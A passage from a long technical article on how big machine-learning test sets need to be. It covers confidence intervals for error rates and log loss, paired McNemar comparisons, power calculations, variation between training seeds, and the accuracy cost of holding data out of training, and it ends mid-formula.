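The product en is the expected number of mistakes, so relative precision depends almost entirely on how many mistakes the model makes on the test set. With 100 mistakes, the measured error rate is precise to within about 20% of its value, and with 400, to within about 10%. A half-width of one tenth of the error rate requires 3,458 test examples at 10% error, 38,032 at 1% and 383,776 at 0.1%. When a field's error rates fall by a factor of ten, its test sets must become about ten times larger to keep the same relative precision.

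Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues (1998) give a rule for handwriting recognition in *What size test set gives good error rate estimates?* If the error rate is around 1%, a test set of at least 10,000 independent characters gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 1.25 times the best recogniser's error rate on the test set, or 1.25% if the test error rate is 1%.

The guarantee fails when the measured error rate is less than 1/1.25, or 80%, of the true rate. A recogniser with a true error rate of 1% makes 100 mistakes on average in 10,000 characters, with a standard deviation of about 10. The guarantee fails if the recogniser makes fewer than 80 mistakes, which happens about 2% of the time, below the 5% allowed.

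Fewer characters would do. The 1997 handbook chapter gives the formula

$$n = \left(\frac{z}{\beta}\right)^2 \frac{1-E}{E},$$

in which z is 1.65 for one-sided 95% confidence. Let β be the largest acceptable gap between the true and the measured rate, as a share of the true rate. A factor of 1.25 corresponds to β = 0.2, and at 1% error the formula then gives about 6,700 characters. Rounding up to 10,000 makes the rule easier to remember: collect enough examples to expect about 100 mistakes. That is 1,000 examples at 10% error and 100,000 at 0.1%.

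The rule assumes that the test examples are independent. Characters written by the same person resemble one another, so the laboratories that donated the handwriting in the 1997 collection wanted test sets ten times larger than the formula required.

### Log loss and squared error

Any measure that averages a loss over n test examples has a standard error of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the losses. For error rate, s is √(e(1 − e)), which can't exceed 0.5, but other losses have no such limit.

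Log loss scores the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. Win Vector's blog post *What is a Good Test Set Size?* defines the loss for a probability p as −2 log₂ p. A filter that gives a message's correct label a probability of 99% has a loss of 0.03 on that message, and one that gives it 50% has a loss of 2. The loss grows without limit as p approaches zero. If the filter gives the correct label of one message a probability of one in a billion, the loss on that message is about 60, which adds 0.06 to the average over a test set of 1,000.

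Hoeffding's inequality only works for losses with a known maximum U, so the post treats every probability below 1% as 1%. The largest possible loss is then 13.3, which it rounds up to 14. For losses between 0 and U, the number of examples needed to be within t of the true average with probability 1 − δ is

$$n \geq \frac{U^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

With U = 14, t = 0.1 and δ = 5%, this comes to 36,152 rows. If the maximum loss were 1, as it is for error rate, 185 would be enough. The requirement is larger by a factor of about U² = 196 to allow for the possibility that half the losses are 0 and half are 14.

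No sensible filter has losses like that. Suppose one gives the correct label a probability of 95% on 97% of messages, and 5% on the remaining 3%. Its average loss is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 1.45, so by the ordinary formula about 810 messages are enough for ±0.1. But the 3% of bad predictions account for nearly two thirds of the total loss. If a test set contained very few of them, both the average and its estimated standard error would be too low, as can happen when a filter makes no mistakes on ten examples.

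There are bounds that use the observed spread of the losses and still guard against this. One in Anguita and colleagues' survey, due to Maurer and Pontil, adds to the average loss, for losses between 0 and 1, a margin of

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The second term allows for outliers that the test set may have missed. When rescaled to losses between 0 and 14 and applied on both sides, the bound requires about 4,200 messages for the filter above, five times as many as the ordinary formula but about a ninth as many as Hoeffding's. The survey compared the bounds on losses with the largest variance that their average permitted, which removes the advantage of using the observed variance. In that comparison, Hoeffding's original, sharper inequality was the tightest, and Maurer and Pontil's was looser.

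Squared error, the usual loss for models that predict a number, is even more sensitive to outliers. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, 769 test examples are enough to measure the mean squared error to within 10% of its value. Real errors often have heavier tails. If a model predicts house prices with errors that follow such a curve with a standard deviation of $50,000, a test set of 1,000 houses gives a half-width of about 9% of the mean squared error. If one of those houses is replaced with a mansion on which the model is wrong by $1 million, that house contributes more than a quarter of the total squared error, and the half-width grows to about 56%. Capping the loss would make the measurement steadier, but it would no longer measure the mean squared error, because it would reduce the weight of the large errors that squared error is meant to emphasize.

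The F1 score is not an average over examples and has no simple standard error. It combines precision (the share of flagged messages that really are spam) with recall (the share of spam that the filter flags). Anglin estimates its confidence interval with the bootstrap, which draws thousands of new test sets from the original one, with replacement, and measures how much the score varies among them. In simulations with 30 to 100 texts, a tenth of them positive, the plain bootstrap's nominal 95% interval rarely contained the true score as much as 90% of the time. Adding one imaginary example to each of the four possible outcomes (spam or legitimate, flagged or not) before resampling raised this coverage to about 95% in almost every case.

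## How many test examples does it take to tell two models apart?

Suppose the email provider runs two of its spam filters on 10,000 newly labelled messages. The word-weight filter makes 280 mistakes (2.8%) and the small neural network makes 240 (2.4%). The formula for a single model gives 95% confidence intervals of 2.5% to 3.1% for the word-weight filter and 2.1% to 2.7% for the network. These intervals overlap, but overlap alone does not mean that the test is unable to distinguish the filters.

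Requiring that two models' 95% confidence intervals not overlap is too strict, even when the models have separate test sets. It requires the gap between the scores to exceed the sum of the two half-widths. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is about 1.4 times a single standard error when the two are similar, rather than twice. Cumming (2008), in *Inference by eye*, relates overlap to the p-value, the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the two true values were equal. When two independent 95% intervals just touch, p is about 0.01. They can overlap by about a quarter of one interval's length before p reaches 0.05, the usual limit for calling a result statistically significant. Martin and Hirschberg list confusing an interval with a significance test among the common mistakes of machine-learning research.

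This calculation gives a gap of 0.40 points between the two filters, with a standard error of 0.23 and p = 0.075. It still assumes that the two filters classified different messages, although both classified the same 10,000.

### Counting only the disagreements

In a paired comparison, the provider sorts the messages by which filters got them right. Suppose the counts are these:

| | Network right | Network wrong |
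|---|---|---|
| **Word weights right** | 9,660 | 60 |
| **Word weights wrong** | 100 | 180 |

The filters were both right or both wrong on 9,840 messages, so these don't affect the gap. The network's lead of 40 comes from the remaining 160, where it alone was right on 100 and the other filter alone was right on 60.

If the filters were equally accurate, each of the 160 would be equally likely to favour either one, like a flip of a fair coin. Quinn McNemar published the test based on this idea in 1947. With b wins for one model and c for the other, the statistic is

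$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

The statistic here is 40²/160 = 10, which is above the 5% significance threshold of 3.84 and gives p = 0.0016. According to *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018), Dietterich concluded in 1998 that researchers should prefer McNemar's test to a test that treats the two error rates as separate proportions.

The χ² version is an approximation. *Comparison of ontology alignment systems across single matching task* (2017), on programs that match concepts between databases, recommends it only when there are at least 25 disagreements, and exact coin-flip probabilities otherwise. On the provider's original validation set of 1,000 messages, the network made 24 mistakes and the word-weight filter made 29. If they shared 15 of those mistakes, only the filter was wrong on 14 messages and only the network on 9. That makes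 23 disagreements, so the exact version applies, and its p is 0.40.

The χ² and exact versions of the test can disagree about significance when the p-value is near 0.05. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage. The models' scores differ by 0.46 points. The χ² version gives p = 0.049 and the exact version gives p = 0.054, so neither result is a good basis for declaring a winner.

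### The standard error of the difference

Give each message a score of +1 if only the network is right, −1 if only the word-weight filter is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gap in accuracy, whose true value is δ. The squared score is 1 on the share q of messages that exactly one filter gets right, and 0 on the rest, so the variance of a score is q − δ². The standard error of the average is therefore

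$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{q-\delta^2}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{q}{n}},$$

because δ² is usually tiny compared with q. In the example q is 1.6% and the standard error is 0.13 points, so the gap is 0.40 points with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.65.

Pairing helps more when the models share more of their mistakes. If the two filters' mistakes were unrelated, both would have misclassified only about 7 messages, and they would have disagreed on about 507. The standard error would then be 0.23 points, the same as with separate test sets. Models trained on similar data usually share many mistakes. Kotawala compared every pair of five open language models on four benchmarks and found that the paired design needed fewer questions than the unpaired formula in all 40 comparisons, by a median factor of 2.15.

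### How many examples a given gap requires

A test set should be large enough that a real gap will probably come out significant. The probability that it does is the power of the test, and 80% is the customary target. For significance, the measured gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors. The measured gap varies around δ, and it exceeds this threshold 80% of the time if δ lies a further 0.84 standard errors above it. So δ must be 2.8 standard errors, and solving δ = 2.8√(q/n) for n gives

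$$n = \frac{7.84\,q}{\delta^2}.$$

| True gap δ | q = 1% | q = 5% | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 784 | 3,920 | 7,840 |
| 0.5 points | 3,136 | 15,680 | 31,360 |
| 0.1 points | 78,400 | 392,000 | 784,000 |
| 0.01 points | 7.84 million | 39.2 million | 78.4 million |

When q is 5% and the gap is 0.1 points, the better model is the only one right on 2.55% of the examples, and the other model is the only one right on 2.45%. Detecting the gap is then like telling a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from a fair one, which takes 19,600 flips. Only one example in 20 counts as a flip, so the test set needs 392,000 examples. That is 39% of a dataset of a million examples, but only 0.04% of a dataset of a billion.

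Two pairs of models with nearly the same gap in accuracy can take very different numbers of examples to tell apart. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 multiple-choice questions, Kotawala finds that 778 questions are enough to separate the second- and third-ranked models on one leaderboard, which are 1.73 points apart. Separating the fifth and sixth, which are 1.88 points apart, takes 5,786 questions. The formula gives a q of about 3% for the first pair and 26% for the second.

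The provider can measure q before anyone labels a message. A spam filter has only two answers, so when two filters disagree, exactly one is right, and q is the rate at which they disagree on unlabelled mail. Staff then need to label only the 19,600 disagreements among the 392,000 messages. Those labels are enough to measure the gap between the filters' error rates, but not either rate itself. With more than two classes, both models can be wrong in different ways, so the disagreement rate is only an upper limit on q.

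Software for these calculations can give the wrong sample size when people adapt it to paired data. A common adjustment multiplies the sample size for separate test sets by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' right and wrong answers. Kotawala tried this with five formulas and tools for models that are 65% and 60% accurate, with ρ = 0.3. Three of them, including the widely used G\*Power, gave 515 examples instead of the correct 1,028, because their output accounts for the variance of only one model's score, while the variance of the difference depends on both.

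Significant results from a test set that is too small also tend to overstate the true gap. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulates a comparison in which 2,000 examples give nearly 80% power and 500 give about 25%. With 500 examples, the true gap is 1.4 standard errors instead of 2.8, so the measured gap has to be well above the true one to be significant. Under a normal approximation, significant results at that size overstate the gap by about 85% on average. At 2,000 examples, the simulated overstatement is only about 10%.

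### Can 10,000 examples detect a 0.1-point gain?

Ng expects 10,000 examples to give a "good chance" of detecting a 0.1-point gain, but whether they do depends on q. In *Statistics for machine learning*, a thread on a forum for students of Ng's courses, Watts objects that the measured accuracy of a 90%-accurate classifier has a standard deviation of 0.3 points on 10,000 examples, so a 0.1-point gain is well within the noise. Watts does not account for pairing, and so overstates the noise when the two models make similar mistakes.

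With q = 1%, the standard error of the difference is 0.10 points, equal to the improvement. The better model then scores higher about 84% of the time, but its lead is statistically significant in only 17% of tests. With q = 5%, the standard error is 0.22 points, and the better model scores higher about 67% of the time, with a statistically significant lead in only 7% of tests. With 10,000 examples, 80% power requires a gap of 0.28 points for q = 1% and 0.63 points for q = 5%.

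Ng's claim is therefore wrong if "detecting" means getting a significant result, but Ng doesn't seem to mean that. In a footnote to the same passage, Ng writes that most teams outside academic publishing don't bother with significance tests, and that he rarely finds them useful for measuring interim progress. There is a good argument for skipping them. Suppose half of a team's proposed changes raise accuracy by 0.1 points and half lower it by 0.1, that q is 1%, and that the team tests each change on 10,000 fresh examples. Keeping every change that scores higher gains 0.034 points per proposal on average. Keeping only the significant improvements gains 0.008, because the team throws away most of the good changes. Stricter evidence is easier to justify when most proposals do harm, when a change makes the system slower or harder to maintain, or when a researcher wants to publish the result.

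### Training the same model twice

McNemar's test compares two finished models. Researchers more often want to compare two training methods, and one training run is only one sample of what a method produces. Varoquaux's *Model evaluation, a machine-learning bottleneck* distinguishes evaluating a given prediction rule, as a hospital would before using it, from evaluating a procedure that produces such rules.

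Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the initial parameter values and the order of the training examples. A number called the random seed determines these choices. With a different seed, the same code and data produce a different model and usually a different score.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, trained models on five tasks in images, language and biology, 200 times for each source of randomness. Drawing new training and test data caused the most variance. Changing only the initial parameters generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the data or repeating the hyperparameter search. For their classifiers, the variance from new data was close to what the binomial formula predicts from the size of the test set alone.

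Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained one small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 random seeds. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. On ImageNet, Picard started from pretrained networks and retrained each with 50 seeds. The standard deviation was about 0.1 points and the range was a little under 0.5 points. Picard notes that the field widely considers a difference as large as that range significant.

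Part of this variation still comes from the test set, because two runs with the same true error get different examples wrong and so score differently by chance. If exactly one of two runs is right on a share q of the n test examples, this chance variation gives each run's score a standard deviation of √(q/(2n)). For two of Picard's CIFAR-10 networks, q might plausibly be 8%, which gives 0.20 points on 10,000 test images. Real differences between the networks would then have a standard deviation of only about 0.11 points. More test data would reduce the chance variation but not the real differences.

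Results can vary far more in fine-tuning, where developers train an existing model further on a small specialised dataset. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned language models with five seeds on standard language tasks. On one task, RTE, it found a variance in accuracy of 18.2, which is a standard deviation of 4.3 points. No seed was consistently better than the others.

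In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) report that they spent weeks interpreting score differences between versions of language models they were fine-tuning to reason in Greek, and built five more training collections to improve the scores. Then they trained one version three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions. The 7.7-point range was larger than every difference they had been interpreting. Most of the drop to 68.7 was in logic questions, where the score fell from 56.2 to 35.6.

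They put the sampling error of a benchmark that size at ±3.4 points. If that is the usual 95% half-width, the standard error is about 1.7 points, compared with a standard deviation of 4.4 points among the runs. The standard deviation is only a rough estimate because it comes from three runs, and two good runs and one collapse don't look much like a normal distribution. Still, they calculate that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would have taken about 11 seeds per version, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would have taken about 40.

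Language models trained from scratch seem steadier, at least on scores averaged over many tasks. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and found training highly consistent apart from some outlying runs. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last tenth of a training run three times on different data. The three runs averaged 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 over ten tasks, but their scores on one task, CSQA, ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. Repeating only the last tenth probably understates the variation between full runs.

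Few developers can afford to train a large model ten times to measure how much its scores vary between runs. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) offer a way to estimate this variation from a single run. They trained twenty models of a billion parameters, changing the random seed for the initial parameters in ten and for the data order in the other ten. Across benchmarks, the variation between seeds correlated closely with the variation between the last few saved versions of a single run (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). On the benchmark ARC Challenge, scores varied by 1.7 points within the last 30 saved versions of one run. A researcher who reports a 1-point gain there from a single run can compare it with the variation between that run's saved versions, without any further training.

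### When more runs help more than more examples

Let σ be the standard deviation of the true error between runs of the same method. If researchers train each of two methods once, the gap between the two models has a variance of 2σ² from training and about q/n from the test set. Training variation is the larger part once

$$n > \frac{q}{2\sigma^2}.$$

With σ = 0.1 points and q = 5%, this happens at 25,000 test examples. If one method is truly better by 0.1 points, a single run of each would rank them wrongly 24% of the time, even with unlimited test data. Detecting this difference with 80% power would take at least 16 runs of each method, however large the test set.

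Pairing can also reduce the number of runs needed. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend giving both methods the same seeds and data splits wherever possible, and comparing them within each pair. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) did this for a method that trains a language model on artificial sequences before real text. Across three seeds, the ordinary model's average score was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, a range of 0.5 points, while the gain from the method was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7. On BLiMP, a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a comparison on a single seed could have shown the method either helping or hurting.

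Fixing either the initialization or the data order makes results look only slightly more stable, because the effects of the two sources of randomness don't simply add. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five 300-million-parameter models for each case and measured a standard deviation in loss of 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the initialization varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied.

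Differences between training runs don't matter to a provider that has already trained its two filters and will use one of them. If the network's true error is lower, users benefit even if a lucky seed is the reason. The differences do matter if the provider plans to retrain the filter every month, or if a researcher claims that networks are better than word weights.

### Statistical and practical significance

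The null hypothesis of McNemar's test is that two models are equally accurate, which is almost never exactly true of two different models. For any fixed gap, χ² grows in proportion to n, so a large enough test set makes even a trivial gap significant. For example, the provider with 10 million labelled messages might compare two filters with q = 5%. If it holds out 1% of the messages, a measured gap must reach 0.14 points to be significant. If it holds out a third, the gap need only reach 0.024 points, or about one message in 4,200.

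At that size the test can also distinguish two runs of the same method. If σ is 0.1 points, two networks that differ only in their seed would differ significantly about 87% of the time on the 3.3 million messages. The result would be correct, since one network really is slightly better, but the difference would be due to the seed rather than the method.

Bouthillier and colleagues therefore require an improvement to be meaningful as well as statistically significant. They estimate the probability that method A beats method B in a paired run, and the evidence must rule out 50% and be consistent with 75% or more. They chose the 75% threshold by comparing published improvements with benchmark noise. They calculate that applying this criterion reliably takes 29 pairs of runs, which is feasible for small networks but hardly for large language models.

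When choosing between two finished models, the provider has to decide how large a gain is worth having. Suppose the network must be better by at least 0.2 points to justify its running cost. On the 10,000 messages, its measured lead was 0.40 points, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.65. The network is very probably better, but the interval includes gains too small to justify the cost. If the true gap is 0.40, the provider would need about 31,000 messages for an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 0.2.

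## What does a model lose when data are held out of training?

Every message that the provider holds out is one fewer for the filter to learn from. How much this raises the filter's error depends on its learning curve, which gives error as a function of the number of training examples. Most learning curves fall steeply at first and then flatten, and researchers usually describe them with a power law:

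$$\text{error}(m) = c + a\,m^{-\beta},$$

where m is the number of training examples. The constant c is the floor, the error that this kind of model would still have with unlimited data. The rest, am^(−β), is the reducible part, and the exponent β determines how fast it shrinks. At β = 0.3, doubling the training data removes about 19% of it.

The formula predates the large models it now describes. In *Learning Curves* (1993), Cortes, Jackel and colleagues used it to decide whether to spend three weeks training a new digit-reading network on 60,000 images. They extrapolated from smaller training sets and predicted that the new network would have less than half the error of the older one. The full run agreed well with the prediction.

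*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) offers a reason for the curve's shape by treating a task as many kinds of situation that a learner must master. If all K kinds are equally common, the share still to be mastered after m training examples falls exponentially, as e^(−m/K). If a few kinds are common and most are rare, with the k-th most common occurring in proportion to k^(−(1+s)), the share falls as a power law, m^(−s/(1+s)). Spam probably resembles the second case, since a few big campaigns send much of the mail and many small ones send the rest.

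### Measured exponents

Ding (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, had 127 graduate students fit this formula to six types of model on 18 public datasets, the largest with 53,940 rows. The median exponent was 0.495 overall, 0.325 for random forests, 0.480 for boosting (which adds decision trees one at a time to correct earlier mistakes) and 0.830 for linear models on classification tasks. Students who followed the same protocol on the same data got exponents that differed by about 14% on average, because they prepared the data differently.

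Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, fitted curves from 10,000 to about 10 million rows and found exponents from 0.006 to 0.34 on eight datasets. Richman (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models*, found an exponent of 0.409 for predicting motor-insurance claims. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found 0.435 for language models, with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 0.47. These studies measured error differently, so their exponents are only roughly comparable.

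A high exponent does not necessarily mean that holding out data makes a model much worse. In Rubachev and colleagues' study, the highest exponent belongs to a dataset of financial-market records on which models largely stop improving at about a million rows. The reducible part of the error shrinks so fast on this dataset that little of it remains.

### The cost of a held-out fraction

If developers hold out a fraction γ of N examples, they train on (1 − γ)N. Putting this into the formula gives

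$$c + a\,[(1-\gamma)N]^{-\beta} = c + (1-\gamma)^{-\beta} \cdot aN^{-\beta}.$$

Holding out a fraction γ of the data therefore multiplies the reducible error by (1 − γ)^(−β) and does not change the error floor. For small γ, the reducible error rises by a fraction of about βγ.

| Exponent β | One third held out | One fifth held out | 1% held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +4.1% | +2.3% | +0.1% |
| 0.3 | +12.9% | +6.9% | +0.3% |
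| 0.5 | +22.5% | +11.8% | +0.5% |
| 0.83 | +40.0% | +20.3% | +0.8% |

The multiplier depends on the held-out fraction and not on N, but the precision of the test depends on the number of held-out examples, so the sensible fraction changes with the size of the dataset.

Suppose a team has a million examples and β = 0.3. A model trained on all of them would have a true error of 10%, of which 5 points are reducible. If the team holds out a third of the examples, the reducible part grows from 5 points to 5.65, and the model's error is 10.65%. If it holds out 1%, the error is 10.015%. Now suppose another team has only 1,000 examples of an easier task, and a model trained on all of them would also have an error of 10%, with 5 points reducible.

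| All examples | Held out | Test examples | Added error | 95% half-width at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | one third | 333,333 | 0.65 points | ±0.10 points |
| 1 million | 1% | 10,000 | 0.015 points | ±0.59 points |
| 1,000 | one third | 333 | 0.65 points | ±3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.015 points | ±18.6 points |

With a million examples, raising the held-out share from 1% to a third narrows the confidence interval's half-width by 0.49 points but raises the model's error by about 0.63 points. That extra error affects everyone who uses the model, and few teams need to know an error rate of 10% more precisely than the ±0.59 points that a 1% share gives. With 1,000 examples, the same change narrows the half-width by about 15 points, and a 1% share would be only 10 examples, too few to learn much about the model.

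The small team is worse off if its task is as hard as the large team's. On the same learning curve, a model trained on 1,000 examples has about 40 points of reducible error. Holding out a third of the examples adds 5.1 points of error, and the confidence interval on the measured error still has a half-width of about 5 points.

These estimates come from a fitted curve, which can be unreliable. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on how performance grows with scale. Forty-five of them fitted a formula, usually a power law, and the survey shows that the choice of formula and training runs can change the conclusions. For example, Ding quotes an exponent of about 0.095 for language models from Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 study, far below 0.435. Kaplan's formula has no floor, so its exponent describes the whole loss, which falls proportionally more slowly than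 the reducible part alone.

The assumed floor affects the exponent more than it affects the error added by holding out data. Suppose the large team wrongly assumed that its floor was zero. All 10 points of error would then count as reducible, and an exponent of 0.15 would give the curve the same slope at a million examples. Holding out a third of the data would add 0.63 points on this curve, compared with 0.65 on the original.

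### When held-out data are free, and when they are expensive

The calculation assumes that the team would otherwise have trained on the held-out examples. Developers of large models often have too little compute to process all their data. Qin and colleagues call such training compute-bound. They took their training text from a collection of 150 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and their largest run used only 30 billion of them. Setting aside 5 million documents for validation therefore did not reduce the training data for any run.

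Holding out data also does almost no harm in the model-bound case, where a model is too small to benefit from more data. In the data-bound case, where developers have enough computing power to use all their text, the learning curve shows how much performance the model loses. Developers can train on repeated or paraphrased copies of the remaining text, but Qin and colleagues found that this makes up for less of the missing data as models grow.

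Holding out data hurts a model most when labels are scarce. One collection of 510 contracts, for example, cost an estimated $2 million to label. Holding out a third of it would use about $670,000 worth of labels for evaluation, and replacing the lost training data would mean paying for half as many labels again.

The formula can also understate the loss, because it treats all examples as equally useful for training. When data change over time, developers often hold out the most recent examples, which most closely resemble future cases. On three datasets, Rubachev and colleagues restricted the training rows to periods unlike the test period. They then added between 5,000 and 40,000 validation rows from closer to the test period to the training data of one model, TabPFN. When there were few training rows, this greatly improved its predictions, and adding more rows helped more. A neural network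 that used the same rows only to choose its settings gained little from having more of them.

But the validation rows were also useful for selection. As the number of older training rows grew, TabPFN's predictions for the test period began to get worse, even with the validation rows included, while the network's generally stayed stable or improved.

### Refitting on all the data

The simplest way to recover the lost training data is to choose a model using the held-out data and then retrain it on all the data. If the large team had held out a third, retraining would bring its error from 10.65% back down to about 10%. The published estimate would somewhat overstate the final model's error, which is usually safer than understating it.

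But as with the spam filter, nobody has tested the refitted model. Judging by the learning curve, refitting should improve the model on average, but it is a new training run, and some runs go badly. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's work on Greek, one of three runs of the same version scored more than 7 points below the others. A team that refits on all its data has no held-out data left to detect such a failure. The settings chosen before refitting may also not suit the larger training set. Many developers stop training when the validation error stops falling, but when they refit on the validation data, they can only guess the stopping point from the earlier run. Rubachev and colleagues also found that larger networks became more worthwhile as the training set grew, provided that the test data came from the same period as the training data, so a size chosen on part of the data may be slightly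 too small for all of it.

A team can avoid part of the problem by retraining on the combined training and validation sets before it uses the test set. The email provider could have retrained its chosen network on those 9,000 messages and tested it on the other 1,000. The result would then have applied to the filter it shipped, although that filter would still have been trained without the 1,000 test messages.

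Refitting on all the data makes little sense after a 1% hold-out. It would double the compute used for final training to gain 0.015 points, while the ImageNet networks that Picard retrained with different seeds varied by about 0.1 points.

### Cross-validation for small datasets

The team with 1,000 examples can use five-fold cross-validation, which scores every example while each model trains on 800. If the 1,000 scores were independent, the confidence interval's half-width would be about 1.9 points, compared with 4.2 for a single test set of 200. The scores aren't quite independent, because any two of the five models share three quarters of their training data. For this reason, Baygin and colleagues warn against treating the spread of the fold scores as an ordinary confidence interval.

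*Beating the Hold-Out* (Blum, Kalai and Langford, 1999) proves that, under mild conditions, cross-validation estimates error more accurately than a single held-out fold, but it doesn't show by how much. The proof applies to a model that picks one of the k fold models at random for each prediction, whereas most people refit on all the data. At β = 0.3, the five models from five-fold cross-validation have 6.9% higher reducible error than the refitted model, so the estimate is again slightly pessimistic.

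### Progressive validation

Blum and colleagues also introduced progressive validation, which uses each held-out example first for testing and then for training. Developers set aside n examples and train a model on the rest. They test the model on the first of the n examples, add that example to the training set, and retrain. They repeat this for each remaining example, and the share of mistakes is the estimated error rate.

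In progressive validation, each prediction is a fair test because the model has learned only from earlier examples. Blum and colleagues proved that Hoeffding's inequality holds as it would for an ordinary test set of n examples, even though the model keeps changing. On average, the models have trained on half of the examples set aside. In an experiment on artificial data, five training examples followed by ten progressive ones gave both a better model and a better estimate than nine training examples and a separate test set of ten. The task favoured the method, since accuracy jumps from near chance to near perfect at around ten examples.

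The estimate describes the average of the successive models, whereas developers normally want to use the last one. If the large team makes a single pass through its million examples and counts mistakes throughout, then on a learning curve with β = 0.3 the average reducible error is 43% above the final model's, and the estimate is 12.1% instead of the final model's 10%. Counting mistakes only over the last third of the pass reduces the excess to about 0.3 points and gives the estimate a half-width of about 0.10 points. The final model has still trained on all million examples.

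Retraining after every example would be far too slow for most models. But some models learn from a stream of examples and have to make a prediction before each update anyway, so each example can be used for testing before it is used for training. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes how Google used this method, called progressive validation, for its models of which search advertisements people would click. Google could use all the data for both training and testing, which mattered because small improvements were valuable and took a great deal of data to detect. The test also resembled actual use, where a model trained on the past predicts the next click.

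The scores are hard to interpret by themselves because the difficulty of the task changes from hour to hour. If half of all advertisements get a click, even perfect probabilities have an average log loss of 0.69 (in natural logarithms), compared with 0.10 at a click rate of 2%. McMahan and colleagues therefore looked only at relative differences between models on the same data.

Companies still evaluate models this way. *Efficient Hyperparameter Search for Non-Stationary Model Training* (Isik, Fahrbach and colleagues, 2025) describes it for advertising and recommendation systems, whose training sets can reach hundreds of billions of examples. On 24 days of advertising data, the losses of five models varied much more over time than between models. But the losses rose and fell together, so subtracting one model's loss from the others' removed most of the variation, as in a paired comparison.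 *RecNextEval* (2026), a software tool for testing recommendation systems, has a model predict users' choices in one period, then lets it train on their actual choices before the next period.

Some developers of such systems still keep separate test examples. *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) evaluates a recommendation model on 47 consecutive batches of TikTok data, each with 2.6 million training examples and 10,000 test examples. The test examples make up about 0.4% of the data, so training on them would have improved the model very little.

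The usual form of progressive validation also assumes that each outcome is known before the next case, as *A Time-Synchronous Prequential Evaluation Framework for Next-Week Student Disengagement Prediction* (2026) points out. When the task is to predict whether a student will stop using an online course next week, the outcome isn't known until that week is over, so a model that trained on it any earlier would be using information it could not have had.

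Training a language model in a single pass over its text gives a similar estimate without extra work, because the model predicts each batch before learning from it. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) compares training runs by their training loss averaged over the latest 10 billion tokens. This loss is a fair test only when the text is new to the model. On a second pass, or on a repeated passage, it becomes ordinary training error.

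## Is there a best fraction to hold out?

Examples held out for testing can't be used for training, so some fraction should balance the two needs. Researchers have derived such fractions since the 1960s, and their answers range from a few per cent to nearly all of the data. They disagree mostly because they chose to minimise different things. Getting the steadiest estimate of the error requires holding out far more data than getting the best model.

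### The steadiest estimate of the error

Highleyman's rule of testing on at least half of the sample came from minimising the variance of an error estimate. Afendras and Markatou (2015), in *Optimality of Training/Test Size and Resampling Effectiveness of Cross-Validation Estimators*, pursue the same aim for random cross-validation, in which researchers split the data at random J times, train and test each time, and average the J test errors. If V is the variance of a single test error and C is the covariance between two of them, the variance of the average is

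$$\frac{V - C}{J} + C.$$

Extra splits shrink only the first term, because all the splits reuse the same data. V and C both depend on the size of the training set. Afendras and Markatou find that the variance is lowest when the training set is half of the data, whatever its distribution, for linear regression with squared error, for logistic regression, and for predicting with a plain average under a broad class of losses.

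This criterion ignores that a model trained on half the data is worse than one trained on all of it. Afendras and Markatou rely on Burman's (1989) correction for that bias. In Burman's simulations, the correction barely changed the variance once there were more than four repeats and at least 24 examples. Afendras and Markatou also assume that examples greatly outnumber predictors. Dobbin and Simon (2011) studied the opposite case, classifiers that use more genetic measurements than there are patients. They counted bias as well as variance, and Joseph reports that their simulations favoured holding out a third of the data over holding out half.

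For a single split, the answer can be close to 100%. Larsen and Goutte (1999), in *On Optimal Data Split for Generalization Estimation and Model Selection*, asked how far the test error typically falls from the lowest error that the model could reach with unlimited training data. Take linear regression with d parameters, m training examples and n test examples. The lowest possible squared error is the variance of the noise, σ². Training on m examples adds about σ²d/m to it, and the average over the test set varies around the result with a variance of about 2σ⁴/n. The mean squared distance between the test error and σ² is then roughly

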